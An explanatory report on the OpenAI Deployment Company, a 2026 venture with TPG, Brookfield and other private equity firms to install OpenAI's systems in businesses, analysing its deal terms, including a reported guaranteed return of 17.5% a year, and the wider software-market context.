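# OpenAI's joint venture with private equity firms to sell AI to businesses

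## OpenAI, private equity and the market for business AI before March 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formed the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, with private equity firms and other investors to build its AI systems into the daily work of companies. The plan became public on 16 March 2026, when Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026) that OpenAI was in advanced talks with TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield Asset Management. OpenAI launched the company on 11 May.

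When the talks began, OpenAI earned most of its revenue outside the enterprise market and faced a strong rival within it. Private equity firms had invested heavily in the software sector, where investors had begun to lower their valuations for fear of AI.

### How a private equity firm works

A private equity firm, or buyout firm, is an investment manager that buys companies with its clients' money and borrowed money, runs them for some years and sells them. The clients, mostly institutions such as pension funds and insurers, commit money to a fund, which buys a limited number of businesses, called portfolio companies. *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance* (Strömberg and Thomann, 2026), a review of the research, describes the usual terms. A fund lasts ten years, sometimes with an extension, and holds each company for three to seven. The firm collects a yearly fee of 1.5% to 2.5%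 and about a fifth of the profits, but typically gets the profit share only after clients have earned a minimum return, often 8% a year. The portfolio company owes the debt, so lenders have no claim on the fund if that company fails.

Private equity firms aim for a return well above that minimum. The *Global Private Equity Report* (2026) from Bain & Company, a consultancy separate from Bain Capital, gives a target of 2.5 times the money invested over five years, or about 20% a year. Bain's benchmark prices show how much growth this takes. If a company earns $10 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, it costs $140 million at 14 times earnings. The fund borrows 36% of that and puts in about $90 million, so it needs about $224 million after repaying the lenders. If it repays no debt before selling the company at 15 times earnings, earnings must reach about $18.3 million, a rise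 of nearly 13% a year. Repaying part of the debt earlier would reduce the required growth to the 10% to 12% that Bain gives. In 2015, when funds borrowed more, paid less interest and could count on rising company prices, 5% was enough.

Many funds were also late in selling their companies. According to Bain's *Private Equity Outlook 2026* (2026), the industry held 32,000 unsold companies worth $3.8 trillion, and companies that were sold had been held for about seven years on average. In Bain's analysis of older funds, returns stopped improving at around seven years. Buyout firms in early 2026 therefore had good reason to look for ways to raise their companies' profits quickly.

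A private equity firm also had more say over its companies' spending than an ordinary shareholder would. Strömberg and Thomann describe a typical board as three people from the private equity firm, one or two managers and two or three outsiders. Sekhon, Wassner and colleagues (2025) explain in the legal guide *Private Equity 2025* that the owners approve budgets through the board and often require a separate shareholder vote on budgets and strategic plans. An owner can put an AI programme into the annual plan and ask why it is late, but the managers do most of the buying. They negotiate for protections such as the freedom to sign routine contracts below a set value and to depart from the budget within agreed limits, according to *Management protections* (2026) by the law firm DWF.

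Private equity deals also depend on the class of share each party holds. Common equity is ordinary ownership, with no promised return. Its holders are paid last and keep whatever remains. Preferred equity is paid first and often carries a set return. If investors put $50 million into preferred shares with a fixed return of $10 million, they are owed $60 million before common shareholders receive anything. They would take all the proceeds if the company sold for $60 million, while a sale at $300 million would leave $240 million for the common shareholders. Buyout funds often hold the preferred equity in a portfolio company and leave the riskier common shares to its managers. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI was offering the firms preferred equity in the March talks, while its rival Anthropic was offering common equity in a venture of its own.

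### OpenAI's position in early 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it had raised $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* put the value afterwards at $840 billion. On those figures, the $110 billion bought about 13% of the company. OpenAI left the round open to other investors, and ION Analytics (2026) later gave its size as $122 billion.

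At the end of February OpenAI had annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $25 billion, including $10 billion from enterprise customers, according to one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. That split is consistent with what Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told CNBC in January. TechInformed reports that she put the enterprise share at roughly 40% of revenue and said it should approach 50% by the end of the year. To reach 50%, enterprise revenue would have had to grow by half even if the other $15 billion had not grown at all.

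OpenAI counted more than 9 million paying business users at the time. Yet Reuters reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was widely seen as ahead in the enterprise market, with stronger adoption among corporate clients. Reuters gave no figures, so this is best read as a report of Anthropic's reputation. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) had similarly reported in early February that OpenAI was pushing into enterprise services as its rivals gained ground. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public, perhaps within the year, which made winning corporate customers more urgent.

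### Frontier and the engineers who install it

Axios was describing Frontier, which OpenAI released on 5 February. Large companies use it to build, deploy and manage AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps and operate other software. According to OpenAI (2026), the platform first connects a company's scattered databases, customer records and internal applications so that every agent works from the same information. It also provides a place for agents to run code and handle files, and ways to measure their performance. Each agent has its own identity and a defined set of permissions, like an employee's account.

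OpenAI described an unnamed customer whose engineers spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents now search the logs, documents and code for the likely cause, which OpenAI says cut the work from about four hours per failure to a few minutes. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first to adopt Frontier, which was available to only a limited group of customers at launch. Bowden (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pulls in $110B From Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank at $730B Valuation* that the February investment deal made Amazon's cloud division the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier.

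OpenAI argued for Frontier on the grounds that companies were now held back by how they built and ran agents, rather than by the intelligence of the models. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it was selling a platform, but there was some outside support for it. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI*, published on 17 March, mentioned that more than a few chief executives had complained of losing time and money on failed AI experiments.

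OpenAI offered its software along with forward-deployed engineers (FDEs), who work inside a customer's organisation to build and install systems there. The title comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company with roots in defence work, whose early employees sometimes worked from military bases and ships. Accounts of the title's origin differ. *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?*, by Fourth Age, a firm that sells services to Palantir's customers, traces it back about two decades. Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, dates it to 2011 and says Palantir gave its solutions and integration engineers, whose jobs had low status, a grander name.

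Fourth Age maintains that the job is different from consulting. An FDE builds the system instead of recommending one, and tells the product's developers which features are missing, so that the next customer needs less custom work. Without this feedback, the software company is running a consultancy, and its revenue can grow only about as fast as its staff. FDEs are also expensive. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, gives a median advertised salary of more than $188,000, against roughly $145,000 for traditional software engineers, and reports that advertisements for FDEs between January and August 2026 were up more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025.

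OpenAI first supplemented its own engineers with staff from other firms. On 23 February it announced multi-year partnerships with four consultancies (*Introducing Frontier Alliances*, 2026). McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) would help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini would also advise, but would mainly connect Frontier to customers' data and existing systems. Each firm agreed to set up dedicated, OpenAI-certified teams to work alongside OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers (FDEs). Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said OpenAI chose consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the companies it wanted to reach.

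But those relationships belonged to the consultancies, which were free to use them for other AI companies. Quinn notes in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast-track Enterprise AI* that all four had earlier made deals with OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic. A McKinsey partner whose client needed agents could recommend Claude. OpenAI did not control this sales channel, which is probably part of why it wanted a company of its own.

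### Why AI worried private equity

For about a decade, buyout firms regarded software as close to an ideal purchase. Most business software is sold by subscription, often at a price per user, so it brings in revenue every year. Hinds (2026), in *Private Equity's Exposure to the Software Reckoning*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, adds gross margins of about 70% and the capacity to carry debt. Software accounted for roughly 18% of the value of US private equity deals in 2025, up from an average of about 14% over the decade. S&P Global's *Private equity's volume of software deals slowed as AI risks grew* (2026), using the firms' own statements, reports that software made up about 2% of the assets managed by Apollo, 7% at Blackstone and KKR, and 11% at TPG. Within TPG's private equity business, the share was 18%. TPG was also due to put the most money into OpenAI's proposed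 venture.

The decline in software stocks worsened sharply in the first week of February, after Anthropic released a legal tool for Claude and investors began to ask whether companies would keep paying for specialised software if a general AI model could do the same work. By 5 February the S&P 500 software and services index was on course to lose more than $950 billion in market value in just over a week, according to Singh, in *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption*. Over three months the sector had trailed the wider S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points, a gap that BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) ranked among the worst in three decades. Reuters' *Analysis-Software selloff is disrupting some M&A and IPO deals, US bankers say* (2026) reported that on 11 February the index was still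 about 25% below its October level.

Along with Anthropic's tool, OpenAI's own products had worsened a problem that OpenAI was about to offer to help private equity firms with. Struta (2026) counted Frontier among the product launches that had alarmed investors. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, asked whether Frontier's agents, which can operate programs such as Salesforce and Workday, might eventually replace those programs.

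When listed software shares fall, private owners of software companies can expect a lower price when they sell, and debt magnifies their loss. The fund bought the $140 million company with about $50 million of debt and $90 million of equity. If buyers will now pay a quarter less for the same earnings, the company is worth $105 million. The debt is unchanged, so the fund's equity is worth about $55 million, a loss of 39%.

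Buying companies also became harder, because a bid depends on a guess at what the company will sell for five years later. Scott Denne, an analyst at S&P Global's 451 Research, said that investors did not feel they had "clarity on how to price the risk of AI". One reason, according to Bain (2026), is that buyers used to judge a software company by its recurring revenue and by how much its existing customers spent from year to year, and these numbers are a poor guide if AI can do the work customers bought the software for. AI features also cost money each time someone uses them, while ordinary software costs almost nothing per use. Lenders grew wary too. Tracy and Azhar reported on 23 February that software companies were putting off debt deals as borrowing costs rose.

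By 3 March, PE News' *The software referendum* (2026) described the market for subscription-software deals as largely on pause. Buyout totals for technology as a whole fell later. PitchBook data cited in Axios' *Tech private equity is "frozen"* (2026) show that technology buyouts worldwide averaged $43.4 billion a month from September to February and rose to $52.6 billion in March. They then dropped to $9.3 billion for April and May combined, with May not yet over. Large deals take months to negotiate, so bankers may well have seen the stoppage before it appeared in the data.

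Private equity executives disagreed about how bad the software downturn was, and their views tended to match what their firms owned. David Sambur of Apollo, which had little invested in software, predicted a "multi-car pileup" in an interview for Bloomberg's *Apollo Sees Prolonged Period of Software Pain for Private Equity* (2026). Robert Smith, whose firm Vista Equity Partners specialises in software, wrote to investors that AI would "enhance software, not replace it", as quoted in Reuters' *Software sell-off disrupts M&A, IPO deals* (2026).

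Hinds made the more careful case for calm. Large organisations can take up to a year to approve new software, and they stay with what their staff know. OpenOffice has long been free and works much like Microsoft Office, but few enterprises have switched. This seems a better argument about the speed of change than about its eventual extent. OpenOffice offered the same tool for less money, whereas an agent may do some of the work of the people who use the tool, and a vendor that charges per user loses revenue when its customers employ fewer users. Still, Paul Wick, a technology investor whom Struta interviewed, saw no real sign that corporations had replaced their large software suppliers with programs they had written using AI.

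Private equity firms also owned companies outside software, many of which, Axios noted in March, did not know how to use AI. These companies could easily buy licences from OpenAI or Anthropic, but would then need someone to make the systems work. AI companies could reach such businesses much faster through an agreement with one buyout firm than by approaching each of them separately.

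## The joint venture proposed in March 2026

### The first reports

Reuters' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026), published on 16 March, described the plan, citing four people who knew of the talks. Private equity investors would commit about $4 billion to a new company at a pre-money valuation of about $10 billion. The company would sell OpenAI's business products to the firms' portfolio companies and to other customers. TPG would be the anchor investor, putting in the most money, and Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield would be co-founding investors. All four would get board seats. The investors would also get early access to OpenAI's enterprise tools and some influence over how their portfolio companies deployed its technology. The sources said the parties had made no final decision and the terms could change.

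A pre-money valuation is the value the parties put on a company before new investors add their money. Because this company did not yet exist, the $10 billion was in effect a price for what OpenAI would contribute, presumably its technology, name and some of its engineers. The $4 billion of new money brings the post-money valuation to $14 billion and makes up about 29% of it. That percentage is only a rough guide to the investors' share of any profit, because preferred equity has its own payout rules.

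Bloomberg's *OpenAI in talks for $10 billion joint venture with PE firms* (2026) reported the same two sums later that day, also citing unnamed sources. This makes the figures more credible, though the two outlets may have shared some sources.

OpenAI, TPG, Advent and Brookfield declined to comment to Reuters. Bain Capital did not respond to Reuters and declined to comment to Bloomberg. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told Reuters in a statement that OpenAI was "building a deployment arm" to work directly with companies and embed AI throughout them. She promised more "when details are finalized". Simo also wrote about the deployment arm on social media that day, without mentioning investors, money or valuation. OpenAI had confirmed the business but not the private equity firms' part in it.

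According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), Simo told staff in an internal memo at the start of April that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, would move to special projects, including a potential joint venture with private equity firms. Lightcap would report directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

On 17 March, Axios reported that the partners probably would not share control of the company, despite the term "joint venture". Its source expected OpenAI to own most of the company and staff it with forward-deployed engineers, who would build customers' systems as well as give advice. The private equity firms would be minority investors and the first customers. This fits the 29% stake calculated from Reuters' figures, which would leave OpenAI with about 71% if it held all the rest.

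Axios compared the plan to Avanade, which Microsoft and Accenture formed in 2000 to install Microsoft's software in large companies. Accenture later took control, and Microsoft kept a minority stake. Under OpenAI's plan, OpenAI would keep control, and its partners would bring money and customers instead of a large staff of consultants.

### What OpenAI stood to gain

Private equity firms control many companies and influence how those companies budget for software and AI. Three of Reuters' sources said this was why both OpenAI and Anthropic were courting the firms. In a second Reuters report, on 23 March, Vinn and Hu (2026) wrote that the AI companies could reach potentially hundreds of established businesses through these firms. One of the first report's sources said the venture could also help distribute Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform. Axios wrote that OpenAI could test services at the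 firms' companies before selling the same services to businesses that private equity did not own.

OpenAI hoped to list its shares on the stock market, which gave it a reason to hurry. Bloomberg noted that AI companies needed more paying business users to offset the cost of developing models and justify their valuations. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, one of OpenAI's consulting partners, told Vinn and Hu that there was "a big race to lock in as much enterprise" as possible, since a company with a customised model in its systems finds it harder to switch.

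The $4 billion was a small sum for OpenAI, less than 4% of the $110 billion it had announced in February, but it was a large budget for engineers. It would pay roughly 4,250 forward-deployed engineers for five years at the median advertised salary of about $188,000, not counting benefits, travel or the purchase of other companies.

Sending engineers to customers costs money immediately, while revenue from the systems they build comes later, if at all. A company about to go public would rather not show prospective shareholders these growing costs. Two people told Vinn and Hu that a separate venture could absorb the upfront costs and ease the pressure on OpenAI before a listing. Whether this would improve OpenAI's own accounts depends on the accounting rules for companies it controls. The two people also expected the venture to produce clearer figures for this part of the business, which OpenAI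 could use in its case to investors.

### What the private equity firms stood to gain

Reuters called the venture a "potential lifeline" for portfolio companies exposed to disruption by AI. TPG's accounts show why private equity firms might have wanted one. TPG (2026) told analysts on 1 May that earnings growth alone would have raised the value of its main buyout portfolio by $1.2 billion in the first quarter. But TPG had lowered the earnings multiples it used to value those companies, in line with the stock market, which reduced the portfolio's value by $2.4 billion.

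Yet TPG had reviewed its holdings for damage from AI and found material risk in only a few. In its most exposed fund, these made up 7% of the remaining value of $13.7 billion, or just under $1 billion. In its second-quarter results in August, TPG (2026) put the share at about 5%. TPG assessed the companies itself and had an incentive to reassure its shareholders, so the true share may be higher. Even so, fear for its weakest companies seems unlikely to have been the main reason TPG, the largest investor, joined.

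Jim Coulter, TPG's co-founder, told analysts in May that discussion of AI had so far been all about defence, and predicted that it would turn to offence by the end of the year. He expected AI to be the "most positive weapon" that buyout firms had gained in years, because firms like TPG make money by changing the companies they buy.

A private equity firm gains far more from better portfolio companies than from its share of the fees they pay. Suppose the venture charges a portfolio company $2 million for a system that adds $1 million a year to its earnings. At 14 times earnings, the benchmark purchase price that Bain & Company gives, the portfolio company is worth about $14 million more. If the venture keeps 20% of its fee as profit, it earns $400,000, and the outside investors' combined 29% share of that is about $115,000. The stake itself pays well only if the venture sells to many other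 customers, and Reuters' sources did mention the chance to benefit as adoption spread beyond the firms' own portfolios.

Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026), published as the deals were closing in May, found that the firms hoped to own part of a new McKinsey built around AI, which could produce very large returns. It found that they also knew how little they understood about AI and wanted experts close at hand. Brookfield (2026), which owns industrial and service businesses, said AI had already raised productivity in its companies and that the task now was to move from trials to wide use.

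Expert advice could also help a firm decide what to buy, a choice that uncertainty about AI had made harder. Todd Sisitsky, TPG's president, said in August that TPG's dealings with AI companies, including its investment in the venture, gave it insight into the businesses it was considering buying as well as those it owned. TPG now often assumed significant effects from AI when estimating what a purchase would earn.

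### The promise of early access

Reuters' two reports differ on what the investors would see early. On 16 March, two people said it was OpenAI's enterprise tools, but a week later three people told Reuters that OpenAI was offering early access to its newest AI models.

Few customers could yet use enterprise tools such as Frontier, so early access to them might mean little more than a shorter wait. Early access to models could be worth much more, because a portfolio company could build something its competitors could not yet copy, and a private equity firm could learn which businesses a new model threatened before bidding for one.

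The companies' statements at the launch in May do not make clear whether investors would get early access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) said that the venture's engineers would be able to build for "where OpenAI's frontier capabilities are headed", and that customers would stay closely connected to its research and product teams. This implies that the engineers would know something about coming models, but it is not a promise that investors or their companies could use those models before anyone else. Brookfield explained its investment without mentioning early access. The consultancy Bain & Company (2026), which also invested, advertised "priority access" for its private equity clients, but this was access to joint projects between Bain and the new company.

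A later release showed that OpenAI could not always choose its first users freely. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that in June OpenAI introduced the model, then its most powerful, to about 20 partners approved by the US government. An investor outside that group would presumably have had to wait, whatever OpenAI had promised. Early access to models was probably part of OpenAI's pitch in March, because three people described it, but there is no public confirmation that it became a term of the deal.

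### The case against joining

At least two private equity firms turned down both OpenAI's venture and the similar one Anthropic was planning, according to Vinn and Hu. They were concerned about the economics, the profits and the loss of flexibility. Thoma Bravo, one of the largest buyout firms specialising in software, stayed out after discussions led by its managing partner, Orlando Bravo. A person familiar with the decision said that Bravo questioned the long-term profits of such ventures and that many of the firm's companies were already deploying AI tools. Thoma Bravo declined to comment.

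OpenAI expected the venture to become profitable. A person familiar with its financial plans told Vinn and Hu that demand was strong both for its AI tools and for the engineers who deploy them. The venture would charge for installing systems, take a share of the revenue from products it developed and deployed, and co-own new products it created. TPG pointed to the size of the market. Its partner Peter McGoohan thought AI services would eventually be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year or in total demand, a figure quoted by 

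Zhao, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, from a Wall Street Journal report of late July, without specifying which.

Neither answer fully resolves Bravo's doubt. A large market can still have thin margins, and installation fees are tied to headcount, as in any consultancy. Income from revenue shares and co-owned products could grow faster, but customers would have to give up part of what their new systems earned. A company with its own capable engineers could buy access to the same models and keep all the earnings.

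Some investors also told Vinn and Hu that large private equity firms could already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without committing capital. TPG was one of these firms. Its funds held stakes in both AI companies, and its chief executive, Jon Winkelried, boasted in May that its San Francisco staff were within walking distance of them. TPG invested anyway because it thought too few people could install AI in large companies. Winkelried called engineers with this skill "the scarce commodity right now", and in August Sisitsky described a "tremendous disconnect" between the supply of forward-deployed engineers and the demand for them.

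On 15 April, about three weeks after Reuters reported Thoma Bravo's refusal, Google Cloud (2026) announced a partnership that gave the firm's companies easier access to Google's Gemini models and teams of its forward-deployed engineers. The companies could also sell their software through Google's online marketplace. The European buyout firm CVC made a similar agreement with Google Cloud, which included early access to certain AI products. Both firms got much of what OpenAI was offering without taking a stake in a joint venture, which is good evidence for the objectors.

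Not every firm could necessarily have done the same. Thoma Bravo's companies were worth more than $300 billion combined, according to Bloomberg's *Thoma Bravo Signs Multiyear Deal With Google for AI Adoption* (2026), so Google had a strong reason to send engineers. They were also software companies with their own programmers. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026), the need was greatest among midsized companies that lacked the expertise to deploy AI themselves. A firm that owned many such companies had more to gain from the venture than Thoma Bravo did.

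The supporters had a better reply on flexibility. TPG partner David Trujillo said in a television interview that the arrangement was not exclusive and that portfolio companies could work with other AI providers, according to Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*. This mattered because, he said, many of their executives were still testing tools and comparing costs. But Axios reported in May that investors could not hold shares in both OpenAI's venture and Anthropic's, with Goldman Sachs a possible exception.

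The sceptics also suspected that some firms were joining for show. Buyout firms' clients were pressing them for a clearer AI strategy, and a stake in an OpenAI venture would look like one even if it barely changed a firm's access to AI or its revenue. Trujillo, by contrast, said the demand came from the managers of portfolio companies. Both accounts could be true, and a firm that joined partly to impress its clients might still make good use of the engineers.

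Supporters gave their weakest answer to the objection about smaller investors. The sceptics told Vinn and Hu that any meaningful gain would probably depend on board seats, equity stakes or other terms available only to lead partners. Four people said many of the other firms in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic would take smaller stakes without such roles. These firms could not expect much say in where the venture sent its engineers, so they had to judge it largely as a financial investment. OpenAI's offer of preferred equity with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% made that judgement easier. It also made Bravo's question about profits less important, provided OpenAI could pay.

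## The guaranteed return of 17.5%

In March 2026 OpenAI offered private equity firms a minimum return on their money, regardless of how the proposed venture performed. Private equity investors rarely get such a promise. They usually accept the risk of losing money and expect a high return in exchange.

### How the term became public

The figure first appeared on 23 March in Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026), which also reported Thoma Bravo's refusal. Two people familiar with the talks described a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, well above what preferred equity usually pays. The investors would also rank ahead of the venture's other partners and have protection against losses. Reuters did not specify whether 17.5% was the yearly return or the total return over the life of the investment. On $4 billion, the difference would be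 billions of dollars.

In April the Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture* reported that the investors would commit their money for five years and that OpenAI had guaranteed them a return of 17.5% a year. A person who knew the plans called this "a floor" and expected the actual return to be "much higher". Quartz repeated the annual rate but relied on the Financial Times and Reuters, so its article is not separate confirmation.

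Axios reported two more terms on 5 May, citing multiple sources. Investors could leave after five years, and their profits were capped, though Axios had not yet learned at what level. Axios wrote of "a 17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI", which on its own could mean a single gain over the whole five years. OpenAI mentioned neither the guarantee nor the cap when it announced the company on 11 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*. TPG, the largest investor, declined to comment on the reported guarantee, according to Private Equity Wire.

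Brookfield was more open. On 8 May Anuj Ranjan, who runs one of its listed companies, Brookfield Business Corporation (2026), told analysts that the company's preferred investment in DeployCo had a "minimum return in the high teens", above the company's 15% target. On 31 July, during the company's *Q2 2026 Results Conference Call & Webcast* (2026), the chief financial officer, Jaspreet Dehl, spoke of a "guaranteed return within our targeted range", which Dehl had given in May as 15% to 20%. One of the main investors has therefore confirmed the guarantee on the record, but the exact figure, the five-year term and the cap still come only from anonymous sources.

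Ranjan also listed "early access to models" among the venture's benefits. This is some public evidence for a part of OpenAI's March offer that the launch statements left vague, although Ranjan did not say whether the contract guarantees early access.

### What the promise is worth

Suppose the outside investors put in $4 billion and receive nothing until they leave after five years. If the return compounds, they earn 17.5% each year on the previous year's total. Their $4 billion grows to $4.7 billion after one year, $5.52 billion after two and $8.96 billion after five, or 2.24 times their investment. With simple interest, they earn 17.5% of the original $4 billion, or $700 million, each year and end with $7.5 billion. A single gain of 17.5% over the whole five years would leave them with $4.7 billion, a return of about 3.3% a year.

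The Financial Times' account rules out a single gain of 17.5%, and so do Ranjan's remarks, because that gain over five years is only 3.3% a year, far below the 15% target. The target also counts against simple interest paid at the end, which would turn $4 billion into $7.5 billion over five years, a compound return of only 13.4% a year.

Compounding is therefore the most likely reading. Investors could also earn 17.5% a year by receiving the $700 million in cash every year. They would collect only $7.5 billion in total, but they would get most of the gain earlier. However, none of these reports mentions yearly payments, and it would be odd to raise money for a new business and start handing it back within a year. The calculations below use the compounded total of $8.96 billion.

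A 17.5% return is high for a guaranteed investment. The 8% minimum return common in private equity funds would turn $4 billion into $5.88 billion after five years, about $3.1 billion less than OpenAI's guaranteed minimum. The 8% is also only a rule for dividing profits, so clients get less if the fund earns less, whereas OpenAI has reportedly promised to make sure its investors receive the full amount.

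The investors' own businesses offer other comparisons. Brookfield Business Corporation's second-quarter results (2026) show $13 million of income going to the holders of $740 million of its preferred securities, or about 7% a year. TPG told analysts in August that its TCAP fund, which lends to smaller midsized companies, had returned 9.9% in a year, about 4.2 percentage points more than the market for loans to heavily indebted companies.

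Those returns come from established businesses, and a start-up would normally have to pay more. But the Financial Times noted that 17.5% is roughly the minimum a private equity fund might target when it carries the risk itself. Bain & Company puts the industry's target at 2.5 times the money over five years, which would turn $4 billion into $10 billion. OpenAI was promising nearly 90% of that sum as a minimum.

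### When the guarantee would cost OpenAI money

For the investors' 4/14 share to be worth $8.96 billion after five years, DeployCo as a whole must be worth about $31.4 billion. Its value has to grow from $14 billion by 17.5% a year, the same rate that OpenAI promised. If it grows more slowly, the investors' share is worth less than the floor and OpenAI bears the cost of the difference.

The illustration in the table assumes that DeployCo issues no more shares and pays nothing out before the fifth year, when investors receive the floor or the value of their 4/14 share, whichever is larger. It leaves out the cap.

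| DeployCo's value after five years | Value of the investors' share | Shortfall from the floor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | Zero | $8.96 billion |
| $14 billion | $4 billion | $4.96 billion |
| $31.4 billion | $8.96 billion | None |
| $40 billion | $11.43 billion | None |

If DeployCo were still worth its starting $14 billion, the guarantee would cost OpenAI almost $5 billion. If DeployCo were worth $40 billion, the guarantee would cost OpenAI nothing, and the investors would have about $2.5 billion more than the guaranteed minimum, unless the cap limited them to less.

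OpenAI might not have to pay the shortfall in cash. If the investors rank ahead of it, as Reuters' sources said, they could take their full $8.96 billion out of a company worth $14 billion. Assuming OpenAI owned the rest, its stake would be worth about $5 billion instead of $10 billion, so it would still lose $4.96 billion. It would need to draw on its other resources only if DeployCo were worth less than $8.96 billion.

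DeployCo might issue new shares to employees or to the owners of companies it buys. This would raise the valuation at which the guarantee stops costing money. If the new shares reduced the investors' stake to 25%, DeployCo would have to be worth about $35.8 billion before that stake reached the guaranteed minimum.

### Between a loan and a share

The floor makes the investment resemble a loan. As long as OpenAI can pay, the investors receive $8.96 billion whether DeployCo is worthless or worth $31 billion. If DeployCo is worth more than $31.4 billion, they gain as its value rises, like ordinary shareholders, until they reach the cap.

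How much the investment resembles a share therefore depends on the cap. Suppose, for illustration, that investors could receive at most three times their money, or $12 billion. They would reach that limit when DeployCo was worth $42 billion, so their payout would vary with DeployCo's value only when that value was between $31.4 billion and $42 billion. If DeployCo were worth $100 billion, a 4/14 share would be worth $28.6 billion, but the investors would get $12 billion and OpenAI would keep the other $16.6 billion.

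The true cap may well be higher. The Financial Times' source expected a return far above the floor, and Ranjan told analysts that Brookfield could have "pretty dramatic upside". Both had reason to make the deal sound attractive, but a cap just above 17.5% would be hard to reconcile with what they said.

The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) compared the arrangement to an investment a firm might hold in a credit fund, which makes loans. TPG invested partly through a strategy called Hybrid Solutions, and "hybrid" in finance usually means a mixture of debt and equity. The Next Web also argued that if DeployCo were extremely successful, the investors would capture more of the gains than under a traditional structure. That is hard to reconcile with a cap on their returns, because an ordinary shareholder with 29% keeps 29% of the value however large the company becomes.

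OpenAI thus carries most of the risk that DeployCo disappoints, and gets most of the benefit if it does extremely well. The investors give up the largest possible gains and cannot easily get their money out for five years. They also depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. DeployCo would probably be worth least if companies lost interest in OpenAI's products or switched to a rival's, which would also reduce OpenAI's revenue just as the investors came to rely on it.

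On these assumptions, OpenAI could owe at most $8.96 billion, more than a third of its annualised revenue at the end of February. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion in July. At that valuation, OpenAI could cover the whole sum by issuing new shares worth about 1% of the company. If the valuation fell by 90%, the same debt would equal more than 10% of the company's value.

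It is not known whether OpenAI may pay in shares, though the Financial Times reported that its first $500 million contribution to the venture would consist of its own equity. Both the Financial Times and Axios name OpenAI as the guarantor, but neither explains whether DeployCo has to pay first. Neither the level of the cap nor what the investors could claim if OpenAI failed to pay has been reported. They might rank alongside its lenders or have little more than their shares in DeployCo.

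The Next Web expected accounting and securities regulators to take an interest if the investment looked too much like debt, and the undisclosed terms will help determine how it appears in OpenAI's accounts. Some of those terms may eventually become public through OpenAI's plan to list its shares. The company submitted a draft registration to the US securities regulator in June, but Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* explains that a confidential filing lets the review begin without making the company's finances public.

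### Whether the offer was a sign of weakness

The day Reuters reported the guarantee, the technology writer Om Malik argued in Om.co's *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* that no healthy business needs to offer such terms. His "harsh read" was that OpenAI needed money and that private equity was the last large source of capital available to it, though he said he might be "completely off base".

OpenAI's other fundraising makes a simple shortage of cash unlikely. According to Aesop Academy (2026), OpenAI's $122 billion round, announced in February, closed in March, the same month OpenAI was offering the guarantee. Malik objected that only about $25 billion of the February money was committed for the near term. But $4 billion is 16% of even that sum, and OpenAI could have started with a smaller deployment business and paid for it alone.

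Malik also thought that OpenAI was getting private equity firms to pay for expensive engineering work while they believed they were buying access. The firms do pay for the work at first, but if DeployCo doesn't earn enough, the guarantee requires OpenAI to bear much of the cost, plus 17.5% a year. Investors who were merely being tricked into paying OpenAI's bills would not have got that guarantee.

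Some critics went further. Okoth (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s 17.5% Guaranteed Return Sparks “Terra Luna” Comparisons*, quoted Alex Svanevik, who runs the cryptocurrency data company Nansen, as warning that "we're at the Terra Luna stage of OpenAI". Terra was a cryptocurrency system that attracted deposits with a yield of nearly 20% a year and collapsed in May 2022. The comparison is poor in one important respect, because Terra's depositors could leave whenever they liked, and it collapsed within days when many did, while DeployCo's investors have to wait five years. But Okoth gives projected losses for OpenAI of $10 billion to $14 billion in 2026, so it is fair to ask how the company can promise anyone a return. The promise is safe only if OpenAI becomes profitable or can keep raising money.

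The guarantee is better evidence that OpenAI had a weak bargaining position than that it was short of cash. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's competing offer included no guaranteed return, and Anthropic still found investors, although it raised much less. OpenAI wanted $4 billion quickly for a type of business whose profits some buyout firms doubted, and it trailed Anthropic in the enterprise market. Those are good reasons to pay investors more than a competitor does, even for a company with plenty of cash.

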